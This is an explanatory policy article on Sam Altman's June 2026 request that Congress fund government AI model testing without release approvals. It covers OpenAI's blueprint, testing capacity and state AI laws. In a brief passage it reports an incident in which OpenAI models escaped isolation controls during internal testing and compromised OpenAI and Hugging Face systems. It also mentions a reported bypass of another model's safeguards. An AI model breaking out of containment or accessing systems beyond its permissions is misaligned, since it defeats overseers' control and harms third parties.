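# Sam Altman's June 2026 appeal to Congress: fund government testing of AI models, do not require release approvals

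## What Altman asked Congress for in June 2026

In the first week of June 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT maker OpenAI, went to Washington with two requests for Congress about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. He asked Congress to reject any rule requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model, and to fund more model testing at the Commerce Department. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI testing that week, and OpenAI issued a policy paper that went further than the order.

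The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, does the testing at Commerce. It evaluates models in cooperation with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. By November 2026 the office was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

### The order, the paper and the meetings

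The idea of an approval rule had come partly from the White House. According to the advocacy group Encode, the New York Times and Politico reported before the order that the administration was considering making government testing and approval mandatory for new models. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, then said on Fox Business that models might reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration must approve a medicine before anyone can sell it.

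Trump eventually signed a much milder order, in private, on Tuesday 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. Quartz (2026) attributed the delay to Trump's concern that some provisions would weaken the United States in its competition with China. Under the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers may choose to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. One clause prevents that part of the order from being read as authority for mandatory licensing or "preclearance" (approval before release).

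Altman welcomed the order the same day, writing that it "gets the balance right" in a post reproduced in UPI's *OpenAI CEO Altman to meet with politicians, officials in D.C* (2026). UPI also cited a report in The Hill that OpenAI was among the companies that had worked with White House officials on the order's text.

Sources disagree on the dates of the order and the paper. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), described in its subtitle as a "blueprint for a federal framework", is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the order. OpenAI refers to the order by name in the paper, so it knew at least the order's title when it finished the text. It announced the paper in a web post, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), on 3 June. That probably explains why SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) says the paper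 came out on Tuesday, while a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026), says Wednesday. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, dates the paper correctly but says it came out the day after the order, which would put the signing on 1 June, but the signed text is dated 2 June.

On Wednesday 3 June, Altman met Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. The news site Semafor reported that he also met Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, and several House Democrats who work on AI policy. Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was due to meet him too, but Semafor did not report whether she did. She answered "It's June" when its reporters asked her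 if Congress could pass an AI law in 2026.

Altman also met officials at the White House, but it is unclear which ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Hill that they would include people involved in the order (*OpenAI's Sam Altman to meet with White House, lawmakers*, 2026). Bloomberg named three officials who had led the work on it: Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary; Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director; and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff. Bloomberg could not establish whether Altman would meet any of them.

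Altman's meeting with Sanders, which Altman had requested and which lasted nearly an hour, was about who should own AI companies rather than about testing. Sanders had just proposed that the public take a 50% stake in them. Altman replied that he also wanted the public to hold shares but could not support so high a figure, according to the Associated Press account in Fortune's *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (2026). His talk with Johnson was closer to the two requests. The Speaker told CNBC afterwards that they had discussed what a "light touch" framework might look like, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Johnson committed himself to very little, since "light touch" could describe either a voluntary scheme or a narrow mandatory one.

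### The two requests

OpenAI set out the requests in a press statement on 3 June, which Reuters reported in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (Rozen, 2026). Altman would argue against proposals to require developers to get US government approval before they release new models to the public. He would also ask Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for AI testing. OpenAI wanted the department to expand the testing it already does with companies and to add scientists with expertise in subjects including cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security.

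The first request concerns only a government veto over model releases, and a government can require tests without having that veto. In the story, Rozen does not name a particular bill that Altman opposed.

In an earlier version of the story, Rozen wrote that companies do not have to change their products in response to the government's test results, and that Altman did not want that to change. The Miami Herald posted this version a little over two hours before the fuller one, which omits the point. OpenAI's blueprint likewise lets CAISI recommend safeguards but leaves the developer to decide what to do about them. Altman therefore wanted companies to remain free both to release a model without the government's consent and to leave it unchanged after a bad test result.

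For the second request, OpenAI's blueprint calls for "sufficient funding" and a law that would make CAISI permanent, but it doesn't give a sum. OpenAI says the money should come first because new duties should be added gradually, each with the staff and equipment to carry it out. An office that must test every frontier model with too few scientists will either delay releases or let models through without adequate testing.

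OpenAI had a large commercial interest in the outcome. It was preparing to file for a public share listing that Bloomberg thought could value it at nearly $1 trillion, and Rozen noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits by slowing releases or forcing changes to products. This interest doesn't make the argument about staffing wrong, but it is a reason to examine closely which obligations OpenAI wanted immediately and which it was content to leave for later.

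### Four degrees of government control

Policies for government testing of AI models can take at least four forms, depending on whether the developer must submit the model for testing and whether the government can stop its release. Much of the confusion about Altman's position comes from treating "voluntary" and "approval" as the only two options.

| Arrangement | Must the developer submit the model? | Can the government stop the release? |
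| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary review | No | No |
| Mandatory evaluation | Yes | No, though the release may have to wait for the test |
| Pre-release approval | Yes | Yes, by withholding consent |
| Licence | Yes, if the licence requires it | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing permission |

The developer of Heron, an imagined model, plans to release it on 1 September. Heron writes excellent software. It can also find unknown flaws in the control systems of water plants and write the code to exploit them, and a determined user can use prompts to get around its safeguards.

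Under voluntary review, the developer can choose whether to offer Heron to the government for testing in August. If it does, the testers find the problem and report it, and the developer can strengthen the safeguards, postpone the release or carry on as planned. The weakness of this arrangement is that a developer can skip testing without breaking any rule, and the government may not learn what the model can do until the public does.

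Mandatory evaluation closes that gap. The developer has to hand Heron over before the release, and the testers find the same flaw and recommend, say, that only vetted security firms get access at first. The developer disagrees and lawfully releases Heron to everybody on 1 September, but the government now knows about the flaw. In OpenAI's version the public would learn some of this too, because the developer would have to disclose the findings and how it responded to them.

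With pre-release approval, the test could be identical, but Heron stays off the market until the agency approves it, and the agency can make approval conditional on the restriction to vetted firms. If the agency is short of staff and hasn't decided by 1 September, the developer has to wait, unless the law supplies a default answer. Under OpenAI's plan for mandatory evaluation, by contrast, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline set by law.

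A licence can extend further, both before and after a model's release. The developer might need one before training Heron, and the agency could withdraw it months after the release if attackers had begun using the model against real water plants. A licence can also apply to the company instead of a single model. Altman once favoured a similar approach. In 2023 he suggested that Congress create an agency to license large AI platforms and hold them to certain standards, GZERO Media reported at the time.

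Trump's order relies on voluntary review, while OpenAI's blueprint calls for mandatory evaluation. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic went further and proposed a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), the analyst Shreeya Deshpande of Everest Group called OpenAI's proposal "a credible middle path between voluntary commitments and licensing". In the same article, Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research was less enthusiastic, expecting the rules to make developers more transparent but leaving open whether they would make them more accountable. The Heron case supports that caution, because everyone knows about the water plants after a mandatory evaluation, but the model is still released.

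These definitions describe legal powers, but a government can also pressure developers informally. Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, and Semafor described the reviews under Trump's order as "nominally voluntary". A developer that sells to federal agencies and needs the administration's goodwill may find such a request hard to refuse.

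### Why "no approvals" did not mean "keep testing voluntary"

Some coverage took Altman to be defending the system of voluntary government review of models. The Next Web described the visit as "in effect, an argument to keep it that way". Its article discusses only voluntary review and a "mandatory licence", omitting the option in between, which OpenAI had chosen.

Someone who knew only the press statement and the post on X could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that OpenAI wanted a better-funded version of the existing arrangement. Altman had just praised a voluntary order, and George Osborne, the former British finance minister who now runs OpenAI's work with individual countries, confirmed that week that the company would take part in the reviews. Neither version of Rozen's Reuters story mentions a mandatory test.

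OpenAI writes in its blueprint that once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the government should require developers to have CAISI test their most capable models before release. CAISI's job would be to test and to recommend, "not to approve or block deployments". On the morning of the meetings, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that the company would press for mandatory evaluations, and that it would be too early to discuss requiring government approval until a solid evaluation process existed. His objection to approval is softer than the press statement suggests, since it leaves room to revisit the question.

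OpenAI sets no date for the mandatory stage and does not say who would decide that CAISI was ready. Testing would stay voluntary until someone made that decision, so the funding request matters. If Congress had refused both to require release approvals and to fund testing, Altman would have avoided the approval rule he opposed, but the mandatory evaluation proposed in his company's paper might never have begun.

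On his way into Jeffries's office, Altman told Semafor that policymakers could reconcile the order with the paper, including on mandatory review, because people in Washington had "a very shared view" of what needed attention. He was right legally, because the order's clause against licensing and preclearance limits only what officials may do under that section and does not stop Congress from passing a law that requires tests. His view of the politics was more optimistic, since Trump had chosen a voluntary scheme and let the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decide which models it covers, while OpenAI wanted a compulsory scheme under a civilian office.

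By September, OpenAI had made mandatory rules its main request. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company called on Congress to pass binding national rules, including evaluation before deployment, before adjourning.

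## A required evaluation that cannot block a release

OpenAI describes the mandatory evaluation in two paragraphs of a nine-page paper. It offers its recommendations as guiding principles for Congress, so they do not specify a capability threshold or the length of the deadline. OpenAI has kept to the proposal since June. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) still presented the blueprint as the company's path to a federal law.

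### When the duty begins and which models it covers

OpenAI's condition is that CAISI first has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". A law would have to turn this into something an official or a court can check, such as a fixed date, a number of completed evaluations or a certificate from the Commerce Secretary.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed each provision of the blueprint in an 18 June commentary. She expects a long wait before CAISI is ready, partly because the evaluation methods will take years to build. Researchers have no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of further AI) or the risk that people lose control of a system.

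Testers are further along with cyberattacks than with biological weapons. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Just Security, 2026) says that whether a model can exploit a software flaw has a fairly objective answer, while experts argue much more about how to tell whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Congress could therefore make the cyber tests mandatory first and add other subjects as the methods improve. This would fit with how OpenAI wants CAISI to take on new duties, which is step by step, though OpenAI doesn't propose this order.

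OpenAI wants Congress to keep the duty narrow, applying it to "the most capable frontier models", but does not say where the threshold should be. Lehane raised the same problem about Trump's order in June, asking "when do you hit the capability threshold?" in an interview quoted by SiliconANGLE. By September he was writing that the rules should cover a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and leave startups and researchers alone. Limiting the duty by company or by capability would usually cover the same models, but a small company might one day train a dangerous model cheaply. A capability limit is also awkward to apply, because somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. The developer would presumably do this first, which gives it some influence over whether CAISI sees the model.

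The threshold also matters for competition. Khan compares the evaluation to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to join the leading developers, and notes that OpenAI doesn't say who pays. Gogia, the Greyhound Research analyst, told CSO Online that compliance-heavy rules favour the largest developers, who help write the thresholds and templates that others inherit.

Whatever the threshold, only a public release would trigger the evaluation. A developer could use a very capable model internally for months without having to submit it to CAISI for testing, and models can do damage at that stage. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes an incident during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging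 to Hugging Face, another AI company. A test before public release could have come too late to prevent that. OpenAI had acknowledged the gap in June and proposed having independent assessors (outside bodies that check a developer's models or safety practices) review internal use periodically.

### What CAISI would test

CAISI would examine what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how much risk remains in the system that the developer plans to release. To measure the capabilities of Heron, the imagined model that can attack water plants, testers might switch off its safeguards and have it attack a replica of a plant. They would then switch the safeguards back on and use clever prompts to try to get the same help. Their estimate of the remaining risk would depend on both results and on the release plan, since Heron would be much less dangerous if released only to forty vetted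 security firms than in a free app.

The evaluation covers safeguards as well as capabilities, so a developer can improve its result without making the model less capable. The result also applies only to the safeguards and user access in place during the test. If the developer later loosens a filter or opens the model to more users, the same model poses a different risk.

It is less certain how much a good result would prove. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that approval of medicines works partly because testers know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have well-established measurements and statistics for liver damage. Nobody has a comparable list for frontier models, whose possible harms are partly unknown. If a report found no serious danger in Heron, that would mean only that one team, using particular methods for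 a few weeks, did not find any.

The methods chosen therefore have a large effect on the outcome, and developers would help choose them. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement in particular. Khan accepts that CAISI needs the companies' expertise, but warns that an official body using standards set by industry would give industry preferences the credibility of a government judgment. To guard against this, Khan suggests published methods, independent validation, and a rule that CAISI has the final word on the text.

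### From the findings to the release

Since the developer could reject CAISI's recommendations, the main pressure on it would be having to publish the findings and its response. Because the developer does the publishing, it might write the public account of its own test result. OpenAI doesn't say whether the developer must publish before the release. If the findings on Heron appeared three weeks before the release, water utilities would have some time to protect themselves and customers could ask questions. Publishing on the day of release would give the public an explanation without advance warning.

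Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed account of how Heron breaks into a water plant would be useful to attackers. OpenAI also wants separate transparency reports from developers, and would let them redact material to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan calls these categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything" and proposes that developers file a complete confidential copy with a regulator, and that someone be appointed to rule on disputed redactions. The evaluation findings would need a similar rule, though CAISI would already hold the complete version and could notice if the developer left out the worst part.

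It is also unclear whether a developer could ignore a bad result. Elsewhere in the blueprint, OpenAI says that companies should put "appropriate safeguards" in place and face enforceable consequences if they fail to meet safety obligations. A regulator or a court might treat a rejected CAISI recommendation as evidence that the safeguards were not appropriate. As soon as the blueprint came out, the journalist Shakeel Hashim pointed out that OpenAI does not make clear what should happen if an evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous to release (Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his post in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). Congress would have to say whether following CAISI's advice protects a developer in court and whether rejecting it counts against the developer.

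### When a new version needs another test

Developers change their models often, and OpenAI wants them to be able to keep doing so. It asks for "clear thresholds" for when a later version needs a new evaluation, but does not propose any.

The problem is harder for AI than for medicines. A drug is a particular molecule, so the law can attach a test to it. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug-style rules fit frontier AI poorly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define. A model's behaviour changes with further training, how people use it, and the other systems it connects to. An update that corrects Heron's spelling needs no new test, but one that lets it operate a computer unattended for a week probably does, even if the developer has hardly changed the underlying model.

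A loose threshold for retesting would let a developer submit a modest version and then add capabilities in steps too small to trigger another test. CAISI would have to run more tests under a strict threshold. If every model needed a second evaluation, its workload would double, and it would miss many more deadlines.

### The deadline and the cost of missing it

A developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints". Read literally, "other constraints" would include a delay the developer caused by giving CAISI access late. Congress could prevent this by starting the evaluation period only when the testers have everything they need.

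The case for some deadline is strong, because frontier models go out of date in months. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) notes that federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. An earlier draft of Trump's order set a review period of 90 days, which is still longer than an entire product cycle, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The final order allows up to 30 days.

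An example with invented numbers shows what would happen if CAISI had too few teams to test every model by the deadline. Five developers each submit six models a year, 30 in total. A CAISI team needs 30 days to test one model, and the deadline is also 30 days. Each team can complete about 12 tests a year, so two teams can test about 24 models, and at least six reach the public untested.

With three teams, CAISI can complete about 36 tests a year, which is more than enough on average. But suppose all three teams are free one Monday and four models arrive that week: Avocet on Monday, Bittern on Tuesday, Curlew on Wednesday and Dunlin on Friday. The teams start on Avocet, Bittern and Curlew. Nobody is free to test Dunlin until the Avocet test ends, 30 days after that Monday and only four days before Dunlin's deadline, so Dunlin is released practically untested.

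A formula from telephone engineering, the Erlang loss formula, gives a rough idea of how often this would happen. It applies to an exchange where callers who find every line busy hang up. Here the teams are the lines, and a model that finds every team busy goes untested. If CAISI could test everything, it would have on average *a* = 30 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.47 models in testing at any time. If models arrive at random and CAISI has *c* teams, the share that goes untested is

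(*a*^*c* ÷ *c*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*² ÷ 2! + … + *a*^*c* ÷ *c*!)

| Teams | Untested models a year, at best | Untested models a year, with random arrivals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 6 | about 14 |
| 3 | 0 | about 8 |
| 4 | 0 | about 4 |
| 5 | 0 | about 2 |
| 6 | 0 | fewer than 1 |

With three teams, more than a quarter of the models would go out without a full test. CAISI would need six teams to reduce that to fewer than one model a year, and each team would then be testing only about 40% of the time. Congress might well see the idle time as waste and cut the budget. Real submissions would also cluster more than random ones, because competitors often hurry to answer each other's releases.

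These results depend heavily on the assumption that a test takes exactly as long as the law allows, which leaves no time for a model to wait before testing starts. If the deadline were 60 days, or if tests took only 15, CAISI would finish testing Dunlin with four days to spare. Congress could therefore improve the process considerably, without paying for more teams, by setting a deadline somewhat longer than the test.

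Congress could also change what happens when CAISI runs out of time. Under OpenAI's proposal, the developer can then release the model. Congress could instead give CAISI one extension of, for example, 30 days, or block the release until CAISI finishes the test.

| Default after a missed deadline | Dunlin, with three teams | A lasting shortage, with two teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release | Goes out on time, with at most four days of testing | At least six models a year go out untested |
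| One 30-day extension, then release | Goes out 26 days late, fully tested | Delays build up, and then models go out untested again |
| Refusal until the test is finished | Goes out 26 days late, fully tested | The queue grows by about six models a year |

The extension handles a short surge of work as well as refusal does, and Dunlin's developer loses less than a month. It cannot make up for a lasting shortage of staff. Refusal would still prevent the release of untested models, but the delays would grow rapidly. After one year with two teams, a newly submitted model would wait nearly three months for testing to begin.

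Khan objects to OpenAI's default of automatic release because the process "binds least when capacity is thinnest". The usual precaution is to keep a product off the market until a regulator has finished checking it. Khan would either match CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations or replace automatic release with a time-limited extension.

The default also affects who has reason to complain about a staff shortage. If models had to wait, developers would lose money and would press Congress to hire more testers. If models go out on time, the risk falls on the public, who may never learn that the test was not finished. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI should complete an evaluation after the model is out, or whether the developer must announce that it released the model untested. Both rules would be easy to add and would not delay a release.

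Under OpenAI's proposal, developers could share models with outside researchers and testing firms before or during CAISI's review, so a model that CAISI never reviewed might still have had some independent scrutiny. But the proposal would not make this a condition of releasing a model after a missed deadline.

### Federal buyers as an indirect gate

A developer that released an untested model would still face one restriction, on federal use of the model. Elsewhere in the blueprint, OpenAI says that federal agencies should not use frontier AI on government-owned systems and devices unless the AI has undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". In sensitive settings, agencies should also refuse to buy products and services that rely on unevaluated frontier models. This purchasing ban would affect software companies that build on another company's model. CSO Online expected the ban to split the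 federal market into evaluated and unevaluated models.

Its report on the proposal describes the condition as having "passed" an evaluation, but OpenAI asks only that a system has undergone one. Heron would qualify even with a terrible report, as long as the evaluation was complete, although an agency that read the report could decide not to buy Heron. The condition encourages developers to submit to testing but does not directly make them act on the results.

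If CAISI missed the deadline, Dunlin's developer could sell the model to anyone except the government, because Dunlin would still be unevaluated. The developer would lose federal customers because of CAISI's delay, which seems at odds with the promise of release "without penalty". But the restriction also gives developers with government business a reason to want the test finished. How much federal business they would lose depends on what counts as a "recognized" evaluation. If an independent assessor's report were enough, the developer could get one while CAISI was busy.

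Khan considers this one of the more enforceable parts of the blueprint, since the government controls its own purchases and needs no new legal authority to set conditions on them. Khan also sees a risk that agencies would buy from only a few established companies. Developers that don't sell to the government could ignore the bar, including those that earn their money from consumers or publish their models for anyone to download.

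In May, before the blueprint appeared, Castro worried that the administration might use contract terms to control releases it had no legal power to block, since many frontier developers hold government contracts. A published rule that treats all sellers alike is less open to that abuse than private negotiation. But agencies could later tighten the condition from "evaluated" to "evaluated with satisfactory results", which would come close to an approval requirement for a company with large federal contracts.

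### What the process loses without a veto

Better staffing, a longer deadline and a different default would answer Khan's objection about timing, but not the other objection, which applies even when CAISI finishes every test early. Khan writes that an evaluator without the power to withhold permission is in practice "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

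Khan thinks this is workable for most risks. A developer that ignored CAISI would damage its reputation and might later have to pay for the harm, which is a reasonable deterrent when the harm is something a company can pay for. But it fails in the worst cases. If attackers used Heron to poison a city's water, neither the published warning nor a successful lawsuit would undo the harm, and the developer might not even stay in business long enough to pay. OpenAI gives such cases as the main purpose of its framework, so the objection is hard to dismiss as being about rare exceptions.

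OpenAI's later statements make the gap more noticeable. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that CAISI could help prevent harm before it occurs, "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward". Yet under the June process, accountability afterward is the main check left when a developer rejects a recommendation. In September, Lehane wrote that governments should set shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, but did not say who would enforce them.

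A veto may also improve the tests. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse approval, and argue that each strengthens the other. A regulator can insist on particular test methods because it needs the results for its decision. A company runs more tests than it otherwise would because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. A company with new products on the way also has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator that will review them. CAISI would have little of this influence. A developer could hand over only what the law required, knowing that a poor relationship with the testers could not delay its next model.

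But Carpenter and Ezell doubt that simply copying the drug regulator's approval rules would suit AI, which is hard to define and whose dangers are poorly understood. They recommend first learning from other kinds of regulation and from better tests. That supports OpenAI's proposed sequence, in which the government learns to evaluate models before anyone decides whether it should be able to block them, but it does not support treating mandatory evaluation as the final arrangement.

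*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes going further immediately. A model that failed a mandatory review would stay off the market, though any block would be limited in time and reversible where possible. The government could then hold Heron back for, say, 60 days while the developer repaired its safeguards. Just Security argues that voluntary schemes cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". OpenAI's version would require that developer only to take the test and publish the result.

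### The case for leaving the decision to the developer

The main argument against a veto is that the government could use it for political ends. Castro argues that once companies need permission, technical decisions become political ones. Castro says Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War earlier in 2026 would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up all the company's commercial releases. Sexton wants a power to block releases but concedes that giving it to the executive branch would invite White House interference. Khan, too, calls it a legitimate value that no "single government censor" stands between a company and a release.

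Castro adds that models resemble speech or publishing, for which American law generally punishes harm afterwards instead of requiring permission beforehand. The comparison is less persuasive for a model like Heron, which, unlike a book, could break into a water plant for its user. But the worry about political pressure does not depend on this comparison. Castro supports only half of OpenAI's plan, wanting more money for CAISI and cooperative testing but no general requirement.

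The deadline gives some protection against the same danger, because officials can block a product without formally refusing it. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, describes how this happened in China, where AI services had to register with the government and undergo security assessments. The scheme was meant to be light, but regulators began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and politics, and registration turned into licensing. Under OpenAI's rule, an official could not stop a release by doing nothing. A limited extension would keep most of this protection if the law allowed only one.

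Mowshowitz, who often criticises OpenAI, found little to object to in an evaluation with a time limit and no power to block. Mowshowitz thinks it would help developers, and expects a really alarming result to have consequences even without a veto, because national security officials would intervene and the large developers would heed the warning. Developers show some sign of fearing public alarm. In July Altman told CNBC that companies need to be confident in their safety claims because otherwise the world will "get uncomfortable very fast", a remark that Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) quoted. But this pressure works best on large companies with reputations and customers to lose, and would do much less to restrain a reckless newcomer.

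Mowshowitz's prediction about officials also weakens the claim that the developer would make the final decision on a release. On 12 June, ten days after the date on the blueprint, the US government used an export control directive to suspend access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, it acted after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, not because of a systematic evaluation. OpenAI's plan would deny CAISI the power to block a release, but it does not limit export controls or the other powers that officials might use after reading CAISI's findings. To leave that decision with developers, Congress would have to restrict those powers as well.

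## The federal rules and the override of state laws in OpenAI's paper

The mandatory evaluation would be new, because no state law that OpenAI cites requires developers to submit a model to the government before release. Most of the other duties in the blueprint already exist in California, New York or Illinois. OpenAI wants Congress to make them national and then bar the states from regulating the same risks. Lawyers call this override preemption.

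### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its plan "reverse federalism". States would pass similar laws first, Congress would adopt what those laws have in common, and federal law would then preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks".

The plan began as a fallback while federal legislation was stalled. In May 2026, Lehane said that OpenAI wanted big states to copy one another's laws, which would create a national standard in practice, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. His model was data privacy, where industry lobbyists had won nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they prevented people from suing.

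OpenAI therefore helped shape the consensus that it now asks Congress to adopt. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, told Politico that the company had worked to weaken California's law and had then pressed New York's governor to bring that state's law close to California's. A spokesperson for California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denied that any one party had engineered his decisions. Calvin would have expected OpenAI to lobby for an Illinois bill without outside audits, and he was pleasantly surprised that it endorsed the bill that requires them.

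Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that is trying to preempt state AI laws. According to Politico, a super PAC network that Brockman helps fund spent well over $1 million opposing the House candidacy of the New York law's lead sponsor. That spending is in tension with OpenAI's blueprint, which presents the same law as a model for Congress.

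Under OpenAI's blueprint, states would keep their role in areas such as youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education and literacy. Khan points out that privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses fall outside OpenAI's definition of safety, and that the blueprint doesn't specify who would deal with them. States could presumably keep regulating them, since the preemption would cover only frontier risks.

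The boundary is less clear for laws closer to the frontier. In September OpenAI backed four California bills, including AB 1864. That bill would require AI models to follow federal screening standards meant to guard against AI-enabled biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. Biological misuse is one of the frontier risks in the blueprint, so the preemption OpenAI proposed in June could well cancel a state law it supported three months later. The two positions are consistent because OpenAI says it will support state legislation only until Congress acts. But AB 1864 shows how broadly the phrase "the same frontier safety risks" might apply, and Khan expects years of litigation over it unless Congress defines it precisely.

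### The three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place most of their duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois copied most of that text and added audits.

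The table is based on the text of the laws, as published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | OpenAI's blueprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Keeps it; adds tracking of recursive self-improvement |
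| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Keeps the duty; gives no deadline |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes | Keeps it |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for safety staff | None in the act | Yes, for safety staff | Extends it to employees generally |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | "Enforceable consequences"; gives no amount |
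| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements; 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Gives no date |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois's law was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's signature when OpenAI published the blueprint, and he signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

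### What developers would have to do

Under the state laws, a developer writes its own safety framework and chooses its danger thresholds. It can be fined for breaking that framework, but the laws set no minimum level of safety for models. OpenAI's stricter proposal would require developers to evaluate models for risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) and recursive self-improvement. Developers would then have to adopt "appropriate safeguards" and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A regulator could use the "appropriate safeguards" requirement against a developer that had fully followed a weak framework.

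The blueprint does not define "severe risk", a term that several of its duties depend on. Khan thinks this makes the duties hard to enforce. Congress could use the states' definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

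That would settle most, but not all, of the problem. A break-in at a water plant would arguably fall outside the definition if a human attacker directed Heron, the imagined model from earlier sections, through each step, because a human would be overseeing the attack. The definition also doesn't mention recursive self-improvement. Congress would have to widen it to cover the risks on OpenAI's list.

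Khan considers transparency reports the part readiest to enact, because the states and the large developers have already produced templates. The state laws also partly address her concern about excessive redaction. They require a developer to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the original for five years.

The annual audit would check whether a developer follows the rules, including its own framework. If Heron's developer promised to test every model with the safeguards switched off, an auditor would check whether it ran that test on Heron, but would not necessarily judge whether the test was good or whether Heron was safe to release.

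Khan raises the common concern that the developer hires and pays its own auditor. The Illinois General Assembly tried to limit this conflict of interest by banning financial interests between the two and any payment that depends on the result. The auditor also gets access to unredacted documents. A developer can still choose an auditor known for leniency, so Khan suggests rotating auditors and having them selected independently.

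A more immediate difficulty is finding auditors. Khan writes that qualified firms and common standards for auditing frontier AI do not meaningfully exist. Illinois gave the market about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audits. California has since started on the standards. Newsom signed two bills on third-party audits and independent assessments, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). The shortage is a good reason to phase audits in but a weaker reason to drop them, since few firms will train auditors for work that no law requires.

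OpenAI's proposal would require a developer to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. If thieves copied Heron's weights, the state laws would generally require a report only if somebody was hurt. But OpenAI's reporting rule covers incidents "involving deployed models", while the state laws also cover models that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI's models accidentally broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, so a federal law with OpenAI's wording might not have required a report.

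Defining an incident could also take a long time. Khan cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. She adds that a developer can't observe accidents involving a model whose weights it has published, so the reporting duty would largely miss open models.

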